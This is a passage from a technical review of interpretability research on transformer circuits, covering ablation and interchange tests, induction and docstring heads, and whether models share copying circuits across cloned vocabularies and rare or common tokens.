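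The type of ablation also affects this measure. In their study of rare and common tokens, a small home advantage was statistically significant under resample ablation but not under zero or mean ablation. Zero ablation had also reduced their larger circuits to nearly zero accuracy, which leaves little room for any difference to appear.

A test that repeatedly finds no difference between circuits is convincing only if it can detect a difference when there is one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads, to follow two rules. After one cue token, the model had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and after another, it had to answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablating groups of components confirmed that copying depended on the later attention heads and that answering from the table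 depended on the later MLP blocks.

On those six models, ACDC circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211. Circuit size alone would have given an overlap of 0.141. Transfer efficiency across the rules was −0.056, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This shows that the procedure can detect a difference between attention and MLP blocks. That is an easier case than the one this report considers, in which two groups of attention heads might run the same algorithm on different tokens.

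Transfer also misses differences within an edge. A search that keeps or drops whole edges will record an edge as shared even if the model uses it at different positions or along different directions for words and digits.

### Interchange interventions

Interchange interventions can test what is stored inside a component. They use the same swap as activation patching, but the researcher also predicts the resulting output. The researcher writes down an algorithm with a named intermediate variable, guesses where the model stores that variable, and copies the stored state from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. If the guess is right, the model should give the same answer as the algorithm does on the base input when the variable is set to its value from the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two answers match.

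Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The base input is 17 + 25, where the units add up to 12 and a 1 carries over. The source input is 30 + 47, which has no carry. Doing the base sum with the source's carry gives 32. If swapping the supposed carry state makes the model answer 32, this is good evidence that the state represents the carry, because 32 is not the right answer to either sum.

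For copying, the simplest swap is to take the residual stream at the last position of "7 3 9 1 7" and put it into the run on "maple lantern river cold maple". If the model then answers "3", its later layers can use the state from either token set. The conclusion depends heavily on where the researcher makes the swap. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the full stream at the final position, and in Pythia 160M the swap worked best at layer 11 of 12. By that depth the stream may already contain the finished answer. In that case, a successful swap shows that the model stores the answers for both token sets in a compatible form, but separate heads could have computed them. Swapping the predecessor tag, or the signal that determines where the induction head attends, would test the algorithm's intermediate steps.

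The swap can also be limited to a few directions in the stream. With U as the chosen subspace,

new state = base state − (its part in U) + (the source state's part in U)

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace for which the predictions are most often correct. It is the most fine-grained tool described here, and could in principle distinguish a head that matches words and digits along the same directions from one that uses different directions for each.

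In Mueller and colleagues' tests on the carry variable, DAS produced the predicted answer for 35 per cent of input pairs in the best layer of Gemma 2 2B and 65 per cent in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The failures on the remaining pairs are difficult to interpret, because the model may not use a carry at all, or may store it somewhere that was not searched.

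## How few attention heads carry an algorithm in a small transformer?

A model with only two attention heads needs no circuit search, because a researcher can look at both heads on every possible input. Researchers can use such models to learn how few heads an algorithm needs, but not how many a network uses when it has more than it needs or must also predict ordinary text. To study those cases, they have analysed models with 12 to 32 heads, some trained on a single puzzle and others on general text.

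### Two heads for a name puzzle

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses a simplified version of the indirect-object task with six names. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and an end marker. The model must output the name that occurred only once. Six names give 30 ordered pairs, and either name can be repeated, so there are only 60 possible inputs.

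The models have no MLP blocks or normalisation, and their residual stream is eight numbers wide. A model with one layer and one head narrows the answer to the two names in the input but gives each a probability of about 0.5. When Adhikari split the same number of parameters between two heads, the model answered every input correctly.

One of the two heads attends to both opening names, and its output is closest to the sum of the two names' directions. The second head's output is closest to the correct name's direction minus the repeated name's. For example, if the first head raises both names' logits by 3, and the second raises the correct name's logit by 2 and lowers the repeated name's by 2, the total increases are 5 for the correct name and 1 for the repeated one. The two roles are not fully separate, because part of the second head's output also lies along the sum.

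Adhikari's attention maps seem to show the contrasting head picking out whichever opening name does not recur. In a one-layer model this can only be true on average. The final position's raw attention score for each opening name depends on the token and position of that name, so the third name can change how much attention the first two share but not the ratio between them. The model can still solve the task if one head raises the output scores of both opening names and the other lowers the score of the third name, because the correct name then scores higher than the repeated one. One of Adhikari's tests is consistent with this scheme. When the names were made indistinguishable, the contrasting head attended mainly to the third name's position. A model trained without any position information reached only about 70 per cent accuracy, and its two heads attended in similar ways.

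Every training batch contained all 60 inputs, so the model could not be tested on unseen ones. The attention layer has 256 weights, which might be enough to store the answers. But the one-head model has just as many weights and failed, and the split between the two heads is tidy. Both findings suggest that the two-head model learned a rule instead. This is not a localisation result, however, because the circuit is the whole model.

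Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. In its first layer, the position of the repeated name attends more to the other name than to its own earlier occurrence. In the second layer, the final position attends to the repeated name's position and reads what the first head left there. To see how the second head uses the first, Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from one of the second head's inputs at a time:

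| Input of the second head | Drop in accuracy | Inputs out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | about 100% | 60 |
| Value | about 93% | 56 |
| Key | about 27% | 16 |

The paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to "query-key interactions", but the ablations point to the query and the value. Removing the query signal gave a score of zero, whereas random guessing among six names would get about ten inputs right, so the removal sent the head to wrong names rather than only depriving it of information.

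### One task, three different circuits

In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) gave models more heads than they needed for a task that extends induction into a chain. Given the pairs "C D", "B C" and "A B" and then the query "A", the model has to go from A to B to C to D. Each input interleaves four such chains. Every symbol is a random vector redrawn for each input, so the model can't learn separate procedures for separate token sets.

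A transformer can follow a three-step chain in fewer than three layers, because different positions can join their parts of the chain at the same time. Muşat proves, under simplifying assumptions, that each layer can at most roughly triple the length of chain available at any position. Following D steps therefore takes at least log₃(2D) layers. For three steps this bound is 1.63, so at least two layers are needed.

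Muşat trained three models on three-step chains, each with 12 layers and one head per layer. All three had a mean squared error below 0.01, whereas always answering zero would give an error of about 1. Each used four heads, although three would have been enough. In all of them, the first useful head joined the two symbols of each pair, much as a previous-token head does in induction. After that head, the circuits worked quite differently, even though the models had the same architecture and task.

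To test these circuits, Muşat replaced the attention patterns of all 12 heads. Each useful head attended only to the position its supposed role required, and each idle head attended either to all positions equally or only to its own. The error stayed below 0.05. With these patterns still in place, disabling any one useful path raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89, except for the first useful head, where it was between 0.05 and 0.1.

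That exception follows from the design of the test. The first head lets later heads attend to the right positions, and Muşat had already set those positions by hand. The test is good evidence about what the useful heads carry, but it doesn't check how their attention positions are determined. The idle heads also kept writing to the residual stream, so removing them completely might have hurt performance more.

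A 24-layer model trained on four-step chains had a more complex circuit, with several paths between the same positions. Muşat tracked how it formed during training. An induction mechanism appeared first, using heads in layers 14 and 21, and heads in layers 22, 23 and 24 then built on it one after another. The smaller models might have a spare head for a similar reason, because training extends whatever already works and there is little pressure to merge two heads into one once the error is low.

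### Eight heads for Python docstrings

In 2023, researchers found a circuit that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, or docstring. They found it in a four-layer attention-only model with 32 heads, trained on English and Python code. Docstrings often repeat the arguments listed in the function's definition. If the definition lists "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has already covered "load" and "size", the next argument after the marker "param" should be "files". The model predicted the correct argument about 75 per cent of the time.

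The circuit works in three steps:

- In the definition, head 1.4 copies the identity of "size" onto the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from the comma to "files". The word "files" now carries the tag "preceded by size".
- In the docstring, heads 0.2 and 1.4 perform induction on the word "param". The previous "param" came before "size", so "size" reaches the final position.
- Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match "size" at the final position with the tag on "files", attend there and copy "files" to the output.

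Head 1.4 acts as a previous-token head in the definition and as an induction head in the docstring. Its behaviour depends on the token at its position, and probably on the wider context. Counting heads therefore understates how many operations the circuit performs. The circuit also includes three supporting heads. Head 0.4 supplies information about position, head 0.5 mostly rewrites the current token's vector, and head 1.2 steers attention away from the arguments in the docstring.

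The model could also find the answer by counting, since the third line of the docstring should name the third argument. The researchers saw signs that it did this as well. To isolate the matching algorithm, they added extra arguments to the definition so that counting would give the wrong answer. They then applied resample ablation to every head outside the circuit:

| Heads left intact | Accuracy |
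|---|---|
| None (chance) | 17% |
| The eight heads of the circuit | 42% |
| The eight and head 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight and heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All 32 | 56% |
| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The researchers concluded that their circuit recovered up to half of the model's performance. Measured as accuracy above chance, it recovered 25 of 39 percentage points, or 64 per cent. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) later reported an accuracy of 0.54 for the same eight heads under mean ablation, more than four fifths of the full model's 0.60 to 0.65. It also reported 0.57 for an automatically found circuit and 0.66 for an augmented version of the manual circuit.

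Such differences are common. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested three published circuits, including this one, and found that the scores depended heavily on the ablation method and varied a great deal from prompt to prompt.

The choice of ablation affects which edges belong to a circuit. Conmy and colleagues' search failed to recover the known circuits of two compiled models when it used corrupted inputs, and Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the list of edges treated as correct. In one of the models, an attention head reads only position information from the input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge carrying it counts as necessary. The same edge counts as irrelevant under resample ablation, which leaves the information intact because positions are the same in every input. When Miller and colleagues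 scored the searches against the edges required under resample ablation, all three methods they tried recovered the circuits perfectly.

Some heads also work against the right answer, since removing two of them raises the full model's accuracy from 56 to 72 per cent in the table. Eleven heads match the full model's accuracy, but they may not reproduce its behaviour, because they could be getting different prompts right.

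### What the simple induction story leaves out

Induction ought to be easier to pin down than the docstring task, because the standard account involves only two heads. In 2022, researchers tested that account on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, using causal scrubbing. This method replaces every signal that shouldn't matter under the account with the corresponding signal from an unrelated text. If the account is right, the model's predictions should hardly suffer. Causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately. As Miller and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method is often impractical in deeper models.

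The researchers first gave the model's two induction heads an unrelated text while the rest of the model received the real one. On tokens where induction tends to help, the loss (the average prediction error) rose from 0.160 to 0.213. This gap of 0.053 is the induction heads' contribution, and the researchers score each version of their explanation by how much of the gap it closes.

In the standard account, the induction head's query and value come straight from the token at hand, and its key comes only from the previous-token head. That version restored 35 per cent of the gap. The researchers then let more and more of the real signals through:

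| What the induction heads receive from the real text | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the exact behaviour of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

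In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores, so errors that each look tolerable compound. The query improved most. Three first-layer heads attend mainly to the current token and to earlier copies of it, which changes the token's vector in a predictable way. The induction heads had learned to use this changed vector. The induction heads also take account of the tokens before the current one, so they can match on more than a single word. The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it tends to skip the apostrophe and attend from "ve" to "I".

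The hypothesis in the last row scores well partly because it is weak, since it lets four heads do whatever they normally do. A more specific version restored 89 per cent. It treated the three current-token heads as if they attended only to the current token, and sorted the previous-token head's behaviour into typical and atypical cases.

In a note published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced each head's attention scores in two-layer models with an idealised pattern. For the previous-token head, this recovered 99 per cent of the loss that ablating the head would cause. For the induction head, a pattern that attended to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65 per cent, and adding matches on two tokens recovered another 10.

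These figures are not directly comparable with the 35 per cent, because Scherlis tested where the induction head attends, while causal scrubbing tested which signals determine where it attends. Together, the results suggest that the textbook account describes the head's behaviour better than it describes the connections that produce it.

### Finding the heads without removing them

All of these tests replace or remove a signal inside the model. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, asked instead how a head would respond if the training data changed slightly, for example if it contained a little more computer code. They call this response the head's susceptibility and show that it equals

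χ = −Cov( φ, ΔL )

Here φ is the rise in the model's overall loss when only that head's weights change, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The researchers take the covariance over many small random changes to the head's weights, recording which predictions get worse when the overall loss gets worse. With this formula, they don't have to retrain the model on new data.

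A head's susceptibility, measured relative to other tokens, can also indicate whether the head supports or works against a single prediction. Suppose the changes to a head that raise the overall loss also make "lantern" less likely after a repeated "maple". The susceptibility is then negative, and the head probably supports that prediction. If the same changes make "lantern" more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head works against the prediction.

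The model had three million parameters, two attention-only layers of eight heads each and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and was trained on a large collection of general text and code. Earlier ablation work had identified five heads in its induction circuit: two induction heads, two previous-token heads and one current-token head. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a follow-up on the same model, also notes the current-token head.

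Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern was nearly the same in every head and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The next pattern separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven, and the tokens that distinguished the two groups were largely induction patterns and word endings. The same kind of split appeared in all four models they trained from different random starting points.

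This second pattern accounts for only 1.8 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second, but it is unlikely to be due to chance because it recurs in four models. Susceptibilities also add to the evidence from ablation, since both methods pick out the same five heads even though, token by token, susceptibilities barely correlate with the change in loss after ablating a head. However, susceptibilities don't measure how much of the model's copying those heads account for, and Baker and colleagues consider the quality of their random sampling the main limitation.

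Current-token heads, or close equivalents, appear in three different models. One belongs to the induction circuit here, similar heads accounted for much of the missing query signal in the causal-scrubbing tests, and head 0.5 in the docstring circuit does almost the same job. The two-head diagram of induction does not include such a head. Models trained on text seem to rewrite each token's vector before matching it, and a circuit that omits this step performs worse.

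### Memorised pairs have no clear location

All of these algorithms are rules that apply to many tokens, unlike a memorised table, where learning one entry doesn't help with the next. In a 2024 experiment, a one-layer attention-only model with three heads had to learn an arbitrary answer for each of the 25 possible pairs of five tokens. The heads might have divided the table between them, in which case each head alone would get its own share of the pairs right, and the shares would add up to the whole table.

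The experimenter varied how much each of the three heads contributed to the output. Accuracy across all pairs was highest when they contributed equally, as in training. For individual answers, the results depended on the random starting point: sometimes one head largely determined the answer, sometimes two heads were effective only together, and sometimes there was no recognisable pattern. Training the heads one after another, which should favour a clean division of the table, gave lower accuracy than training them together.

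The model was extremely small, and a larger one might have had room for a cleaner division. The experimenter also lacked a good measure of division of labour. Still, the contrast with copying makes sense. Copying uses the same matching operation for every token, so it can fit into a few heads. To reproduce a table of unrelated answers, the sum of the heads' outputs only has to favour the right token for each pair, and many different combinations of heads can achieve that.

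### One task or general text

Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models are more complicated than necessary because the same network has to serve many tasks. Evidence from text-trained models is consistent with this. Their induction circuits use several first-layer heads where the textbook circuit has one, and it took eleven heads to match the full docstring model's accuracy. Text is also more varied than a puzzle. A mechanism for copying ordinary writing has to handle apostrophes, near matches and phrases of several words, so some of the extra heads may do useful work that the puzzles don't require.

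Even when trained on a single task, though, a model with more heads than it needs tends to use some of the extra ones. The network in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* learned its task with the only two heads it had. Singh and colleagues trained on a similar task with eight heads per layer and found three previous-token heads. Each of the three could bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance on its own, and the connections between the two groups were many-to-many. Muşat's models likewise used a fourth head when three would have been enough.

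The comparison between puzzle-trained and text-trained models is also confounded, because the text-trained models have larger vocabularies, most have more heads, and researchers tested them differently. Isolating the effect of general training would require training the same architecture on puzzles and on text, then applying the same ablations to both models.

In larger language models, the share of a behaviour that the strongest heads account for is even less predictable. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads in a range of models, including GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the gain from seeing a sequence repeated. In Pythia 2.8B, the wider group of heads associated with induction contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, too many for the researchers to assemble a separate control group of the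 same size in the same layers.

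## If a model learns one task in two vocabularies, does it build one circuit or two?

Words and digits differ in frequency and context, so a model might treat them differently for reasons unrelated to the copying algorithm. A cleaner test uses two copies of the same vocabulary. If "maple" is item 512 in a vocabulary of 50,000, its double, written maple′ here, is item 50,512. Researchers encode some texts in the first copy and the rest in the second, then train one model on both. The two copies, known as cloned languages, have the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies. However, the vectors for "maple" and maple′ start out as unrelated random numbers, and the model is not told that they are the same word.

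A model could handle copying in both languages in several ways:

- **Aligned.** It learns nearly the same vector for "maple" and maple′, so every later component treats them alike.
- **Shared without alignment.** Its induction head matches any vector with itself. "Maple" matches "maple" and maple′ matches maple′, although the model never links the two.
- **Separate.** Different heads, or different directions within a head, do the copying for each language.

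The aligned model and the model that shares without alignment each have a single copying circuit, but only the aligned model can readily use a fact in one language after reading it in the other. This distinction matters because most experiments on cloned languages have tested for alignment.

### Fake-English in BERT

The first cloned languages date from 2020 and were tested on BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Karthikeyan K and colleagues created "Fake-English" by shifting the character codes of English text by a constant. *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* (Dufter and Schütze, 2020) reports that they concluded BERT can relate two languages with no common vocabulary, but only if the model is deep and the languages have a similar structure. The number of attention heads mattered little.

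Dufter and Schütze then looked for what makes the two languages align. They shrank BERT to one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and trained it on an easy-to-read New Testament of 17,000 sentences, in English and Fake-English. Their alignment score, from 0 to 1, averages how often a word's nearest neighbour in the other language is its double and how often a sentence's is, at both the input and layer 8.

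| Change to the model or the text | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 |
| Separate special tokens, such as the mask | 0.66 |
| No random replacement words, which can come from either language | 0.68 |
| All three of these changes | 0.12 |
| Much larger model | 0.58 |
| Much larger model with separate position vectors | 0.01 |
| Different halves of the text for each language | 0.25 |
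| Reversed word order in Fake-English | 0.01 |

Reversing the word order hardly affected how well the model fitted its training text, so the model learned both languages but kept them apart. Dufter and Schütze suggest that the position vectors caused this separation. The first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of its reversed counterpart, whose position varies with sentence length.

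They also propose that BERT aligns languages because it has too few parameters to model each one separately. The drop from 0.70 to 0.58 in the larger model fits this idea, though the larger model matched sentences just as well at layer 8. Later experiments on models that predict the next token give the idea less support.

### Cloned English in models that predict the next token

In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. When the text was split equally between two cloned languages, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 26.1 in each. A model trained on half the text in a single language reached 25.3, so adding the second language made predictions slightly worse.

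An unequal split worked better. When one language made up 90 per cent of the text, the model reached a perplexity of 32.8 in the rarer one, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that 10 per cent alone. Schäfer and colleagues measure this as token efficiency, the amount of single-language text that would give the same perplexity divided by the amount the model saw in that language. If the two languages shared everything, efficiency in the rarer one would be 10, since the model could in effect learn it from all the text. It was 2.08. The gain of 1.08 came from nine times as much text in the other language, so each token of that text was worth about 0.12 of a token in the rarer language.

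| Division of the text | Language measured | Token efficiency | Efficiency with full sharing | Worth of a token in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages, 50/50 | either | 0.89 | 2 | −0.11 |
| Two languages, 90/10 | the rarer | 2.08 | 10 | 0.12 |
| Ten languages, equal shares | any | about 1.7 | 10 | about 0.07 |
| Ten languages, one with half the text | a rarer one | about 3.6 | 18 | about 0.15 |

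The last column is a rough conversion that treats every token as equally useful. By this estimate, the model got less than a sixth of the benefit that full sharing would have given it, even in the best case.

Measurements inside the models showed the same pattern. The vectors of a word and its double had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 with an equal split and 0.28 with a 90/10 split, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between gradients, which show how training on a text would change the model's weights, rose from 0.07 to 0.53 for the same text in the two languages. Under the 90/10 split, learning from one language therefore changed the weights in ways that often helped the other. Schäfer and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses circuits, but they didn't trace any. With English and French in place of the clones, they found no evidence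 that an unequal split brought the representations closer together.

Two papers from 2026 continued this work. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained models of 1.1 million to about a billion parameters on up to eight clones with equal shares. Prediction error grew with the number of clones at every model size. A model with 41.9 million parameters needed 5.0 times as much training on eight clones as on one language to reach the same error. Eight completely separate languages would need about eight times as much, if they didn't compete for space in the model. Dividing 8 by 5.0 gives a token efficiency of 1.6, close to the 2024 figure for ten equal clones. So the model probably shared some of what it learned across the languages, but much less than it could have.

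Limited capacity doesn't seem to force sharing, because even the smallest of these models incurred a penalty for every extra clone. The architecture doesn't prevent sharing either. When Howe and Wingate gave each word and its clones identical starting vectors and let training change them freely, the penalty disappeared. Training can therefore keep a shared solution but doesn't find one from a random start. Most of their results come from a single training run per condition.

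Some of the training text gave the same passage twice, in two different clones. The models soon predicted the second version almost perfectly, which they could do by copying the first version and replacing each word with its counterpart. Some attention heads were therefore probably carrying information from one clone to the other. Yet with two clones, the extra prediction error on ordinary text remained. In the main runs, which used models with 14.7 million parameters, it fell only with eight clones. A model can evidently link two vocabularies for one algorithm while keeping them separate for most of its other work.

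### Facts do not cross over, but copying might

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested two cloned Englishes in comparison models of 360 million and 7 billion parameters. They added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as the existence of a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted

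accuracy in language A = α + β_A · (exposures in A) + β_B · (exposures in B)

and reported β_B ÷ β_A, the value of reading a fact in the other language relative to reading it in the language of the question. The result was −2.6 per cent in the smaller model and −1.5 per cent in the larger one. Both are effectively zero, because noise can push the estimate slightly below it.

Gaber and colleagues next forced each word and its double to share part of their vectors. Transfer was 8.6 per cent when they shared 20 per cent of the vector and 82.7 per cent when they shared half, and it approached 100 per cent as the vectors became identical. When the pairs started with the same vectors but could then drift apart, transfer was 78.6 per cent. Howe and Wingate found no remaining penalty under similar conditions, but they measured average prediction error, which may not reveal that a model has become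 partly worse at recalling particular facts.

One control shows why these results can't settle whether copying has one circuit or two. The two languages used the same tokens with scrambled meanings, so token 512 might mean "maple" in one and "river" in the other. An induction head copies a token regardless of its meaning, so a single head could serve both languages. Yet fact transfer was −2.6 per cent, the same as with disjoint vocabularies. A model can therefore fail completely to share facts between languages and still have a single copying circuit.

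None of the studies of cloned languages searched for circuits. They measured prediction error, task performance and fact recall, and compared vectors or gradients inside the models. A future experiment could take a model trained on two clones, find the circuit that copies repeated sequences in each, and compare the two circuits, using repeated searches in a single language as a baseline. A prompt could also distinguish a model that shares a circuit and aligns the two vocabularies from one that shares a circuit without aligning them. After "maple lantern river cold maple′", where maple′ is the double of "maple", an aligned model should favour "lantern" or its double, whereas a head that only matches identical vectors would have no earlier match to copy from.

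### Which heads do related tasks use?

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared attention heads in small models trained on two or more tasks at once. The tasks in each group mostly shared their symbols but required the model to do different things with them. The models had six layers of six heads each. They were trained on short examples of a main task and longer examples of an auxiliary task, to test whether the ability to handle longer inputs carried over to the main task.

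| Main task, trained on short inputs | Auxiliary task, trained on longer inputs | Did the longer range carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Subtraction | yes |
| Addition | Copying the first number | no |
| Copying a string | Recalling what followed an earlier occurrence | yes |
| Copying a string | Reversing a string | no |
| Depth-first search of a maze | Shortest path through a maze | yes |

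In the addition experiments, for example, the training data included addition up to 16 digits and subtraction up to 32. A model trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, while the best of the jointly trained models could add longer numbers. The failures show that long inputs and shared symbols aren't enough. The success with strings is particularly relevant here because recalling what followed an earlier occurrence is the induction algorithm. Results varied considerably with the random starting point, even with the same data.

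To see whether the tasks used the same heads, Cai and colleagues mean-ablated each head in turn and recorded how much accuracy each task lost, which gave each task a map of 36 numbers. They compared two maps by averaging the absolute differences between them. For example, if addition loses 40 points when one head is removed and 5 when another is, and subtraction loses 35 and 10 for the same heads, the average difference is 5 points. If subtraction instead loses 5 and 40, the average difference is 35.

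They tracked this difference over training, along with the gap in accuracy between the two tasks at different input lengths. In most of the related pairs, the difference between the maps rose and fell with the accuracy gap. This did not hold for addition and copying the first number, which are unrelated tasks. Similarity between the attention patterns tracked the gap for arithmetic but not for strings. A head can attend to different positions in two tasks and still be important to both, so the ablation maps are probably the better guide.

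This is evidence that successful transfer and shared heads occur together, but it doesn't show that shared heads cause the transfer. The measure also depends on the model's initial accuracy, since a task with 10 per cent accuracy can lose at most 10 points when a head is removed, while a task with 95 per cent accuracy can lose 95. If the main task fails on the inputs used to make the maps, its map will look different from the other task's even when both rely on the same heads. A stronger test would damage heads that matter for long subtraction and check whether accuracy on long addition falls more than when other heads are damaged.

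### How one circuit can serve any token

A circuit can serve many tokens if positions or roles determine where it reads and it passes on whatever token is there. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced such a circuit in a model with a two-layer encoder, which reads the prompt, and a two-layer decoder, which writes the answer. Each attention layer had eight heads.

Each prompt defines a few symbols and functions and then asks a question. For example, it might state that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The model must then work out "A S B". The function S outputs its second argument, its first, and its second again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The arguments are the first and third symbols of the expression, with S between them. The model finds the first word of the answer like this:

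| Step | Where the head attends | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From B in the definitions to B in the question | B is third in the question |
| 2 | From "blue" to B in the definitions | "Blue" belongs to the third symbol in the question |
| 3 | From the first "pink" in the example to D and S | This "pink" came from the third symbol in the example |
| 4 | From the start of the answer to that "pink" | The first output should come from the third symbol |
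| 5 | From the start of the answer to "blue" | The word "blue" |

In step 3, one head retrieves the position of D and another retrieves the position of S, and comparing them shows that D comes after the function. In step 5, the QK circuit of the output head matches "third" with "third", and its OV circuit copies the colour. If B were green, the positions would be the same and the head would copy "green" instead. The circuit still needs token identity at some points, since it has to match B in the definitions with B in the question, but it doesn't need a separate route for each colour.

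The model was right on 94 per cent of prompts with new combinations of symbols and functions. An earlier version of the paper, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025), reported 98 per cent. Because the task had only six colours, it is a better test of whether one head handles them all than random draws from a large vocabulary would be. Each colour accounts for about a sixth of the answers, so an output head that ignored one colour could attend correctly at most about 83 per cent of the time. The output head attended correctly more than 90 per cent of the time for each of the first three words of the answer.

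Tang and colleagues then swapped the position information for the two symbols in the question at step 1, leaving the tokens unchanged. The output head shifted its attention from the correct colour to the other one, as the account predicts. Shuffling the positions at random had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the head selects by position.

But the swap lowered the model's accuracy only to 76 per cent, because two other heads did similar work at the output. Removing any single head made little difference. The mechanism works across colours but isn't confined to one head per step. A second model, with three encoder and three decoder layers and four heads per layer, had a similar circuit.

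This reliance on position also means that the circuit can handle new combinations of contents only if they appear in the expected places. When the researchers wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance, although every symbol was familiar.

### Symbols the model has never seen

All the symbols in that experiment had appeared in training. Training can't fit a token's vector to the circuit if the token never appears, so a head that works on every familiar token could still fail on a new one.

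A simplified calculation shows when an induction head should be able to match new tokens. Suppose that each token t has a random vector eₜ of length 1, and that learning to match it adds one term to the head's matching matrix:

M = Σₜ eₜ · eₜᵀ, summed over the n tokens seen in training

The score for matching a token with itself is eᵀ · M · e. In a residual stream with d dimensions, this averages 1 + (n − 1)/d for a token seen in training and n/d for a new one. The new token's score comes entirely from its chance overlap with the familiar vectors. For d = 768:

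| Tokens seen in training | Score for a familiar token | Score for a new token | New score as a share of the familiar one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 768 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 66.1 | 65.1 | 98% |

After training on ten tokens, the matrix amounts to a list of those ten, but after training on 50,000 it is close to a general rule that any vector matches itself. By this calculation, an induction head trained on a large vocabulary could recognise repeated tokens from a cloned vocabulary it wasn't trained on. This prediction needs testing, because real token vectors aren't random and a cloned language might occupy directions that the head doesn't respond to.

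The head must also raise the new token's logit. Some models use the same vector for a token at the input and the output, so the OV circuit can generalise in the same way as the matching matrix. Others, including those of Howe and Wingate, learn separate output vectors. An untrained output vector has no relation to the token's input vector, so a head in such a model could attend to the right position and still fail to raise the logit of the token there. Training may make this worse by lowering the logits of tokens that are never the answer.

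Several experiments bear on parts of this prediction:

- **New symbols every time.** Muşat's models coped with freshly drawn symbols in every input. Schäfer and colleagues cite similar work from 2023 with ordinary text, in which a model never met the same cloned language twice but still learned the language to some extent.
- **New tokens with familiar vectors.** Howe and Wingate trained a model on one language and then added clones by duplicating its input and output vectors. The prediction error jumped at first, as it must when a word and its doubles are equally likely, but returned to its earlier level within 2 per cent of the original training steps. The existing circuits could serve the new tokens almost immediately once the vectors matched.
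- **New tokens learned by further training.** Cai and colleagues took a comparison model of 360 million parameters, already trained on text and code, and taught it to solve mazes written entirely in new tokens. The longer its original training had lasted, the better it handled mazes larger than those it had practised on. This suggests that procedures learned on ordinary text can be attached to new symbols, although the researchers did not trace the circuit involved.

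A model is most likely to learn separate solutions when it can memorise what each token does. It can do this in cloned languages, where each word keeps its meaning throughout training. The model can lower its error by learning that "New" often precedes "York" and separately learning the same thing about their doubles. In the colour task, storing "A means red" in the weights would be useless, because A might be blue in the next prompt. Memorising word pairs doesn't help with copying from the context either, because the answer changes with every text. Copying is therefore among the algorithms most likely to share a circuit across vocabularies, even in models that share almost no facts between them.

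## Does the circuit for copying change when the tokens are rare or common?

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the circuits that copy rare and common words of ordinary English in the same model. The work on cloned languages lacks such a comparison of circuits. The circuits for rare and common words might differ because training gives a model fewer chances to fit its weights to a rare word. Niu, Dutta and colleagues, who introduced this copying task in 2025, had also found that accuracy drops on rare tokens.

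The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but each mostly worked on the other kind of token too. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits look specialised if you compare their edges but not if you test what they do.

### One task at several word frequencies

Each test sequence has 21 tokens: five words, a target word, ten filler words and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target word next. The filler separates the two occurrences of the five words, and all the words come in random order, so ordinary associations between them are little help.

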